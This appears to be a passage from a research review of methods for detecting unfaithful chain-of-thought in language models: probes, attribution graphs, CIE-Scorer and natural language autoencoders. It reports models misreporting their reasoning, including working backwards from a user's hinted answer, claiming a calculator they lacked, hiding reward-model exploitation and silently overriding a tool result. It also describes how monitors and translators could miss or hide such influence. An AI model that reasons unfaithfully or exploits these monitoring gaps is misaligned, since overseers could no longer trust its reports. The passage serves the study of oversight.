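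The dip in the middle is also hard to interpret. These probes read one token at a time, like the linear probe that missed the answer in Boppana and colleagues' experiments. The model may have kept the hint available throughout, but at tokens other than the ones probed. A useful control would plant an irrelevant letter in the prompt and test whether its recovery follows the same U-shaped curve.

The second task comes closest to detecting unfaithful reasoning. It leaves out cases where the model resisted the hint, because an overseer can identify them by comparing the answer with the hint. In one ARC-Challenge example, Qwen answered A without a hint and B with a metadata hint, and its reasoning supported B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, while the probe scored the case 0.954.

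The third task is to give a warning before the model has written anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin also report that a probe at this point does about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full trace. That comparison again leaves out resistant cases, which nobody could identify in advance, so the range of 0.65 to 0.82 is a better guide to how well an early warning would work.

### Knowing the right answer is nearly enough

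Suppose a model that gets no hint picks 30, the correct answer, for the right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A hint pointing to 30 gives an aligned case, and a motivated case can only come from a hint pointing to 32, 34 or 60. So on every question that the model gets right by itself, the hint is correct in aligned cases and wrong in motivated ones. A probe could separate the two by detecting whether the hinted option is correct, without detecting whether the hint influenced the model.

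*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this shortcut with similar hints on multiple-choice questions, but the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For each hint that changed an answer, a control prompt used the same kind of hint to point to the answer the model had given without a hint. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions, calling the hint the cause whenever it pointed to a wrong option gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for a linear probe trained on the activations.

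Denamganaï then kept only the questions that the model got wrong without a hint. Every hint in this subset, including the control hints, points to a wrong option, so the shortcut scores exactly 0.5. Both groups also contain the same questions, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The linear probe reached 0.84 on this subset, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.96.

This is good evidence that activations carry information about a hint's effect beyond whether the hint is correct. The estimate is imprecise, though, and Denamganaï chose the token position because a probe performed best there. The estimate also concerns answers given without reasoning, so it doesn't show how much of Mirtaheri and Belkin's result would hold under the same test.

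### Doubt before the hint

A probe that makes its prediction before the reasoning starts may simply be detecting that the model is unsure of its answer. A hint should change the model's answer more easily when the model is unsure.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, studied how a hint's effect depends on the model's initial leaning. They gave MMLU questions to three small reasoning models, adding that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thinks the answer is a particular option. To estimate the probabilities they ran each prompt 200 or 500 times. On average, the hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the hinted option:

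log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + Δ

Here p is the option's probability without the hint, p′ is its probability with the hint, and Δ is the size of the push. The average push was nearly constant for values of p from 0.1 to 0.9. If Δ is 1.5, the effect is as follows:

| Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Likely case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | Resistant |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | Motivated |
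| 0.80 | 0.95 | Aligned |

The same push toward the hinted option produces all three cases, depending on how likely the model already found that option. Motivated cases come from the middle of that range, which is the kind of pattern an RFM can learn. A probe could therefore predict many switched answers from this initial likelihood, even if nothing inside the model yet represented a decision to follow the hint.

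Uncertainty is unlikely to account for everything. The hint's effect varied a lot between questions and options, but it was consistent across sources. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the effects of the friend's hint and the dog's hint had a correlation of 0.86. The model seems especially easy to sway toward certain options on certain questions, and a probe might pick that up too.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by comparing the probe with a simple classifier that uses only the probabilities the model gives the options without a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin report no such comparison. They suggest that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and plan to defend it, but a probe that detects doubt might also reach an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. A measure of doubt could still be useful to someone who only wants to know which prompts need a second look.

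If hints work by shifting probabilities, a switched answer is also a crude sign of their influence. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) instead labels a case as influenced if a misleading hint raises the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set amount. Its linear probe reads the last token of the hint. In the cases where the probe found influence, Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the hint 28.6% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 23.1%.

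But the results for Qwen3-8B show why a probe's output shouldn't be treated as ground truth. In 12.7% of all cases, Qwen wrote in its trace that it had relied on the hint, but the probe found no influence in about 70% of these. Either these statements were often false, or the probe, the threshold or the judge reading the traces was often wrong.

### Giving the text monitor the same labels

The probe had advantages over GPT-5-nano in this comparison. Mirtaheri and Belkin drew the probe's labelled examples from a large set of hinted prompts. MMLU alone supplied 12,800 prompts per type of hint, from 3,200 questions with four options each. GPT-5-nano got a description of the hint and the full trace, but no labelled examples. For two of the three types of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin had also removed the traces in which a text monitor had the clearest evidence. The result shows that a trained probe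 can beat a small monitor without task-specific training on the cases that are hardest for the monitor.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared a text monitor and an activation probe more fairly by training both on the same labels. They also prompted a 14-billion-parameter model, without training it, to judge the traces. The monitored model was Llama-3.2-1B, which they had trained to follow hints.

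On commonsense questions, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.81, against 0.68 for the trained text monitor and 0.67 for the prompted one. The trained monitor also had labels, so labels alone don't explain the probe's lead. On mathematics, the probe did no better than the trained monitor, with AUROCs of about 0.91 for the probe, 0.92 for the trained monitor and 0.88 for the prompted one.

The traces suggest why. When the model relied on a hint in mathematics, its answer contradicted the last step of its calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. For example, it might calculate 32 and then answer 30 because of the hint, a mismatch that a careful reader can see. Commonsense questions allow plausible arguments for many answers, so following a hint seldom produces such an obvious contradiction. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the original reasoning with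 reasoning from unrelated questions whenever the model had relied on a hint. The trained text monitor's AUROC on commonsense questions then rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

But every hint in their setup gave the correct answer, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise questions the model couldn't answer. Angdembay and colleagues' hint data has the same weakness.

Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features play a causal role in motivated reasoning. They also leave open whether the probes work outside multiple-choice questions with planted hints. This is a concern because Angdembay and colleagues' probes failed on human-labelled traces.

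### Forecasts that change while the reasoning stays the same

Sarfati and colleagues studied undisclosed influence using a probe they had trained to predict whether a model's answer was correct, not to detect the influence itself. The model was a smaller forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which reads news articles and gives a probability that its answer is correct. The researchers changed the articles and checked whether the probe's estimate moved with the model's stated probability.

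In one set of tests, the researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In the other, they added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the shift in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability. The estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases.

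The written reasoning was much less informative when articles were removed. How much its wording changed correlated only weakly with the shift in the forecast (rank correlation 0.215). The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these the text changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84 of these 107 cases (78.5%).

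With misleading articles, by contrast, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of the 489 questions. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 12 questions.

The controls are stronger for the text than for the forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues measured how much the wording varies across repeated runs of the same prompt, and subtracted that variation. They did not report a similar correction for the forecasts or the probe, although they had said they expected the forecasts to shift by more than sampling noise.

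Each forecast is an average of only three runs, so two forecasts can differ by chance. If single runs of the same prompt varied with a standard deviation of about 0.066, two such averages would differ by more than 0.05 about 35% of the time, which matches the observed share (460 of 1,303). Some of the 107 cases may therefore involve only chance variation and no hidden influence.

Noise could also produce part of the correlation. The probe reads the activations for the prompt and for the reasoning that led to the forecast. If a run happens to become more confident, its stated probability and the probe's estimate can both rise, regardless of the articles' content. The reasoning may even contain a draft of the probability, which is why Sarfati and colleagues excluded 1,213 of 2,960 test runs from one comparison in a separate experiment with GLM-4.5-Air. Comparing two batches of runs on an unchanged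 prompt would show how much correlation arises without any change in the evidence.

They matched the silent cases with others in which the forecast had moved by nearly the same amount. The probe's estimate shifted by an average of 0.065 in the silent cases and 0.088 in the others, which they take as a sign that the model processes the two differently. But the probe reads the reasoning as well as the prompt, so its estimate might have moved less in the silent cases only because the reasoning changed less.

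The comparison between 0.565 and 0.215 also favours the probe, because the probe's estimate and the stated probability both measure confidence in the answer, while the text score measures overlap in words and characters. Replacing "likely" with "unlikely" in a trace might barely change that score. A better test of the text would have a reader estimate the model's confidence from each trace.

The probe that Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector can't identify an unfaithful trace from that trace alone, because it has to compare two runs, one with an article and one without. Anyone who has both runs can already see whether the article changed the stated probabilities, and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

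## Tracing the computation behind each step

A probe trained on hinted questions can predict that a hint changed the answer, but it doesn't show how the model got from the hint to the answer. Similarly, in the question about Australia's capital, a probe couldn't show whether the model had worked out "Australia" as a step toward answering "Canberra". Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover such intermediate steps. It produces an attribution graph, which maps the parts of a model that contributed to one output token. Researchers can then compare the graph with the written reasoning.

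### Replacing dense layers with sparse features

In each layer of a language model, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each token separately. MLPs are hard to interpret because many of their units are active at once, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It takes the vector x that enters the MLP and computes

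a = f(Ex)

ŷ = Da

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, f sets small values to zero, and ŷ approximates the MLP's output. The list a holds the activations of the transcoder's features. Training pushes ŷ towards the MLP's real output while keeping nearly all of a at zero. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B that turn 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. With so few active, a feature often has a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". Researchers find a feature's meaning by reading the texts that activate it.

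In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for all the MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that excluded easy tokens. They therefore add error terms for each prompt, which make up the difference but have no interpretation, and keep attention fixed as it was in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

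### A graph with four nodes

The nodes of the graph are input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. The strength of the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = (activation of s) × (effective weight from s to t)

The effective weight adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those that go through the fixed attention. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

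In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A simplified graph with invented numbers might look like this:

| Source | Target | Activation of source | Effective weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
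| Dallas | Austin | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Texas | Austin | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| capital | Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

"Texas" receives 2 from "Dallas", so its activation is 2. "Austin" receives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, of which 3 comes through "Texas". A trace that read "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would describe the main route but omit the direct one. The real graph also had a direct route, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt. A graph therefore tends to show how closely a trace matches the computation, and seldom shows a complete match or a complete mismatch.

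The edges are exact only for the activations in the original run. Suppose "Texas" switches on only when its input exceeds 1.5. Halving "Dallas" would reduce that input to 1 and switch "Texas" off. "Austin" would then receive 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5, rather than the 3 we would predict by scaling the edges in proportion.

For this reason, and because the replacement model may work differently from the original, researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers would need the same kind of test to show that the model used "Australia" when answering the Canberra question.

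Such tests don't always give the expected result. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that the model computes the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

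The open-source Python library *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users set features to chosen values. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

### Working backwards from a hinted answer

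Lindsey and colleagues used this method on an unfaithful trace. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

In the trace, the model presents 0.8 as the result of calculating a cosine. In the graph, features for the user's "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 feed into features for dividing by 5, which lead to 0.8. The model worked backwards from the user's answer to find the intermediate value it needed. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division moved the response away from 0.8, so the model was using them.

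Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed this. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

Two other traces served as contrasts. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, it did compute the root of 64, according to the graph. When it had to work out cos(23423) without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model might have done some calculation that their method missed.

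They also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the reasoning consistently ended at the number the user gave. On the square root problem, the model always reached the correct answer, with some second-guessing. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and it shows that the hint determined the answer to the cosine problem. The graph also shows that the model did a division where the text claims to compute a cosine.

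The graph doesn't explain why the model used the hint in the first place, because that depends on attention, which the method takes as given. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to detect undisclosed influence, since the most important thing to explain may be why the model relied on the user's number.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models (models that score responses during training) without disclosing it. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of adding such a verse from about 48% to 12%. When the same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, these features played only a small role in the graph. Ordinary cooking features contributed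 most to the recommendation, possibly because training had made it habitual.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that in the cosine case they had a clear guess about what they would find. Even when the method works, understanding a single graph usually takes an hour or two. They also say that finding nothing suspicious in a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe. They suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, which a classifier could detect without anyone reading the graphs.

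### Predicting errors from the graph

Zhao and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), but it predicts whether a reasoning step is correct, not whether it is faithful. They split Llama-3.1-8B's traces into steps and computed a graph at the last token of each step. They kept the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarised them in a list of numbers, including how many features are active in each layer, how strongly they are active, how densely the nodes are connected, and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output. A standard classifier based on decision trees then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

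The traces came from logic and arithmetic expressions and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the two artificial tasks, a larger language model and a program each labelled every step, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the labels both agreed on. For GSM8K, they used only the language model's labels. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because people often disagree about whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number is correct.

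| Task | Wrong steps (%) | CRV (AUROC) | Best other method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2 | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2 | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| Word problems | 6.6 | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

Wrong steps are so rare that the classifier would raise many false alarms, despite its impressive score of 0.925. At a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 arithmetic steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 errors and flag about 366 correct steps. On word problems, catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean flagging 80% of the correct ones.

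The linear probe may also be weaker than it should be. On two of the three tasks, it performed best at layer 0, the token embeddings, before the model has done any computation. That suggests the probe failed to learn much, since Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes could predict wrong mathematical answers from activations.

The shape of the graph contributed little, although Zhao and colleagues call the list of numbers a "structural fingerprint". Without the measures of connections and paths, the AUROC for arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the statistics on features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.883.

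The signs of error also differed between tasks. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on word problems, and the one trained on word problems scored 0.551 on arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together brought the scores back to 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on word problems.

To test whether these signs help cause errors, Zhao and colleagues changed individual features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In another problem, they amplified a multiplication feature and the model corrected −42 to −41.

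These are two chosen examples, and the first could have a simpler explanation. A change in the last layer's MLP can affect only the choice of the next token, because no later layer uses its output. Setting the feature to zero may just have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", and the text it wrote instead then led it to the right answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the feature caused a mistake earlier in the computation.

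This example also shows that CRV detects mistakes rather than unfaithfulness. The model multiplied too early and wrote down that it had, so the trace accurately reports a mistake. CRV is right to flag it, but a detector of unfaithfulness should not. Conversely, CRV would not flag an unfaithful but flawless derivation of a memorised answer.

### Comparing circuits with the displayed reasoning

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, which uses the same model and Zhao and colleagues' transcoders but tries to detect unfaithfulness. Xu Shen is also the first author of FaithCoT-Bench. CIE-Scorer builds one graph of the written reasoning and another of the computation behind it, then measures how much they differ.

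Tracing every token would be too expensive, so the method first picks a few tokens in each sentence. It computes how uncertain the model was at each token:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is each one's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The method discards the tokens with the lowest entropy.

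For each remaining token, it substitutes another token and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. The token's necessity score combines how much the sentence's meaning changes with how much the model's later predictions change. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1,

importance = necessity × (1 + β × entropy)

With β = 0.5, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.2 scores 0.88, while a connecting word with a necessity of 0.1 and an entropy of 1 scores 0.15. The method keeps the few tokens with the highest scores.

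The first filter could remove tokens that matter for post-hoc reasoning. If a model has already settled on 13 as the hypotenuse, it may write "13" with near certainty, and the filter may discard that token before the method checks how much depends on it.

The method then traces one small circuit per sentence from the chosen tokens. A graph neural network, a network that takes graphs as input, turns each circuit into a single vector, which becomes a node in the internal graph. For the displayed graph, the method averages the model's activations at layer 15 over each sentence, and a small adaptor network makes these averages comparable with the circuit vectors. In both graphs, each sentence has an edge to the next one, plus edges to later sentences with similar vectors.

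The unfaithfulness score is the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two graphs. It looks for the cheapest way to match the sentences of one graph with those of the other, where a match costs more if the sentences have different vectors or different connections:

distance = minimum over π of Σ [α(A(i,j) − B(k,l))² + (1 − α)|xᵢ − yₖ|²] π(i,k) π(j,l)

A and B hold the edges of the displayed and internal graphs, and x and y are their sentence vectors. The matching π(i,k) is how much of displayed sentence i is matched to internal sentence k. The sum runs over all i, j, k and l, and α sets how much the edges count relative to the vectors.

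Suppose a trace has two sentences, and each vector is a single number. The displayed sentences have vectors 1 and 3, and the internal ones have 1 and 2. Both graphs have one edge of strength 1 from the first sentence to the second. If α = 0.5 and π matches the sentences in order, the edges agree and the vectors differ by 0 and 1, which gives 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. Matching them in reverse order gives 1.5, so the distance is the smaller value, 0.25.

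The two graphs describe the same sentences, so the natural matching is already known. Letting the algorithm choose a different one can only make the distance smaller, which could hide a real mismatch.

### A distance trained on labels

The distance sounds like a direct measure of how far the text departs from the computation. But Shen and colleagues train the graph network and the adaptor with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. For a faithful trace, the quantity that training reduces is the distance itself. For an unfaithful trace it is

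max(0, m − distance)

which pushes the distance up to at least a chosen margin m. Training therefore makes the distance small for traces that readers called faithful and large for the others. That makes CIE-Scorer a classifier of human judgments, and a large distance is not independent evidence that the text misreports the computation.

The displayed graph also comes from the model's internals. Layer 15's activations reflect how the model represents its own sentence, which may include information that a reader can't see. In the cosine example, the vector for the sentence stating 0.8 might already contain the division of 4 by 5. The method therefore compares two internal representations of the sentence and doesn't check either against what a reader would understand from the text.

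Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on the benchmark's four sets of questions, using only Llama-3.1-8B's traces. The table gives accuracy followed by F1, both in percent. F1 rewards a detector for catching unfaithful traces without raising false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV retrained on these labels | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
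| Logic | 69.0 / 60.8 | Ran out of memory | 52.9 / 59.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 / 71.5 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 78.0 / 79.7 | Ran out of memory | 70.2 / 69.2 |

CIE-Scorer beats the judge on all four sets, but its F1 lead is under 5 points on three of them. It also learned from labelled examples, while the judge had only a scoring guide.

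A detector's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always answering "faithful". Shen and colleagues report in the earlier benchmark paper that 22% of Llama's AQuA traces were unfaithful. A detector that always answered "faithful" would therefore be right 78% of the time, slightly more often than CIE-Scorer, but it would never catch an unfaithful trace, so its F1 would be zero.

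The figures don't quite fit that 22%, however. An accuracy of 77% means 23 errors per 100 traces. With 23 errors, an F1 of 72.8 requires about 31 correctly identified unfaithful traces, but there would be only 22 to find. Either the test set had a larger share of unfaithful traces, in which case the baseline is lower than 78%, or the F1 is an average over both classes. Shen and colleagues don't report the share in their test sets.

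The ablation table, which shows the effect of removing one part of the method at a time, is another reason to check the numbers. It lists the full method at 78.0 / 79.7 on AQuA and 77.0 / 72.2 on HLE-Bio. These look like the main table's results with the two datasets swapped, apart from a small difference in one F1 score. The main table is probably right about AQuA, since the reported 15.9% improvement in F1 over CRV matches the method's 72.8 against CRV's 62.8.

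The test sets are also small. On the misconceptions questions, the accuracies of all the untrained methods are multiples of 1/90, which suggests the set has 90 traces. With 90 traces, an accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about 9 points. CIE-Scorer's 78.0% isn't a multiple of 1/90, so unless it is rounded, the methods may not have been tested on the same traces.

The ablations suggest that each part contributes something. These are averages over the four sets:

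| Version | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Tokens chosen by entropy only | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Tokens chosen by necessity only | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| No edges between successive sentences | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| No edges between similar sentences | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| No graph network for the circuits | 65.5 | 61.4 |

A more informative comparison would be with a simple classifier trained on the layer 15 averages, using the same labels but no circuits. That comparison is missing, and it would show whether the tracing is worth the extra work.

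Another possible explanation for the results is that CIE-Scorer is detecting errors rather than unfaithfulness. More than half of the benchmark's unfaithful traces end in wrong answers, and CRV has shown that circuits in this same model carry signs of error. Reporting CIE-Scorer's scores separately for right and wrong answers would test this.

One result is harder to explain that way. The distance came mainly from differences between the sentence vectors for post-hoc reasoning, and from differences in the connections for broken chains of reasoning. The training labels only mark whether a trace is faithful, so training didn't directly teach the method to separate the two kinds of unfaithfulness.

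CIE-Scorer transferred unevenly between subjects. When trained on biomedicine and tested on logic, it reached 104% of the F1 it got when trained on logic. For transfers to or from AQuA, the algebra dataset, the figure was mostly below 50%. CIE-Scorer's F1 on AQuA was 72.8 when it was trained there, and half of that is about 36, slightly below the 37 from random guessing. A detector trained on the other subjects would therefore be of little use on algebra, where the model's written steps are most likely to matter.

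### Swapping features between prompts

*How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, AAAI 2026) tested features in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, without tracing a graph. It used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their input activations instead of imitating an MLP.

They gave each model GSM8K problems, either alone or after three examples with worked solutions. They took feature values from the run with the examples, inserted them into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, the correct answer became more likely. With one autoencoder, swapping just two features raised its log-probability by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as likely. In Pythia-70M, the swaps did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely.

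The researchers conclude that CoT prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. The experiment doesn't show this, because they took the activations from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning whose faithfulness they could assess. The swap shows that worked examples change the activations in a way that makes the correct answer more likely. This change could be as simple as a tendency to answer with a number. Measuring whether wrong numbers also became more likely would help test this explanation.

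In Chen and colleagues' control experiment on Pythia-2.8B, swapping randomly chosen features often helped more than swapping the features that differed most between the two runs. They take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many features. If so, a method that traces only the most prominent features could miss much of what the model uses.

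## Turning activations into sentences

A probe is trained for one question and needs labeled examples. Attribution graphs don't need labels, but they are slow to interpret. Some researchers have instead trained language models to translate activations into ordinary sentences. The same translator can be used for many questions, including ones nobody thought of in advance.

### Answering questions about an activation

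An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on an earlier method called *LatentQA* and made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

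new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives v the same length as h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the scaled v is (0, 5), and the oracle continues with the sum, (3, 9).

The oracle learns by predicting the known answers to about a million training questions. Some are about instructions in the studied model's system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

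One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle received activations from one of these models and a direct question about the word, and had to name the word, such as "tree". It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. A user would have had trouble telling which answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

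### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation ĥ. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor reads the description inside a fixed prompt and applies a learned transformation to the activation at the last token. The verbalizer's reward is essentially

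reward = −|h − ĥ|²

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns to bring ĥ closer to h. The reward doesn't require readable English, so both models first learn from summaries written by Claude. In early runs without this step, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

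FVE = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − mean activation|²)

If always guessing the mean activation gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's input was the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The output described a children's verse that was likely to end with "rabbit". It also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, was not in the prompt.

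### Finding what nobody was looking for

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Before seeing these descriptions, anyone studying the model would probably have had no reason to train a probe for the user's native language.

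Another case is closer to unfaithful reasoning. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that instead of the tool. In an attribution graph, features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem, which supported this account.

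*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model, with little loss in FVE. But they take far more compute to run than a linear probe, which needs only one dot product per token. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

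### A translation can be unfaithful too

The translator is itself a language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Suppose a model answers 32 to the right-triangle question after a professor's hint, and its activation contains information about both the professor and the number 32. The translator could infer from these that the model deferred to the professor, even if the model had ignored the hint and reached 32 through an arithmetic mistake. The translation would then be unfaithful in the same way as a chain of thought that rationalises an answer.

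A good reconstruction score doesn't rule this out. Denamganaï proves that the score can't detect a private code. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the rebuilt activations and the score would be exactly the same, but a human reader would be misled. The same holds for any reversible change σ to the text:

(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbalizer) = reconstructor ∘ verbalizer

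Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so their NLAs seem to encode information mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But a description in ordinary English can still be false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) first trained an NLA on implausible descriptions. By Denamganaï's account, it ended up with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. Denamganaï also cites an audit by Hiskias Dingeto that reversed one claim at a time in an NLA's descriptions. For only about 2% of the important claims did the reversal affect reconstruction enough for the claim to count as grounded in the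 activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. These findings come from claims that a reader can check against the input, and it is unknown whether they hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

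Text-only controls test whether the translator adds information beyond the text the model has just read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. Much of a good score can therefore come from repeating recent text, which would give an overseer no new information.

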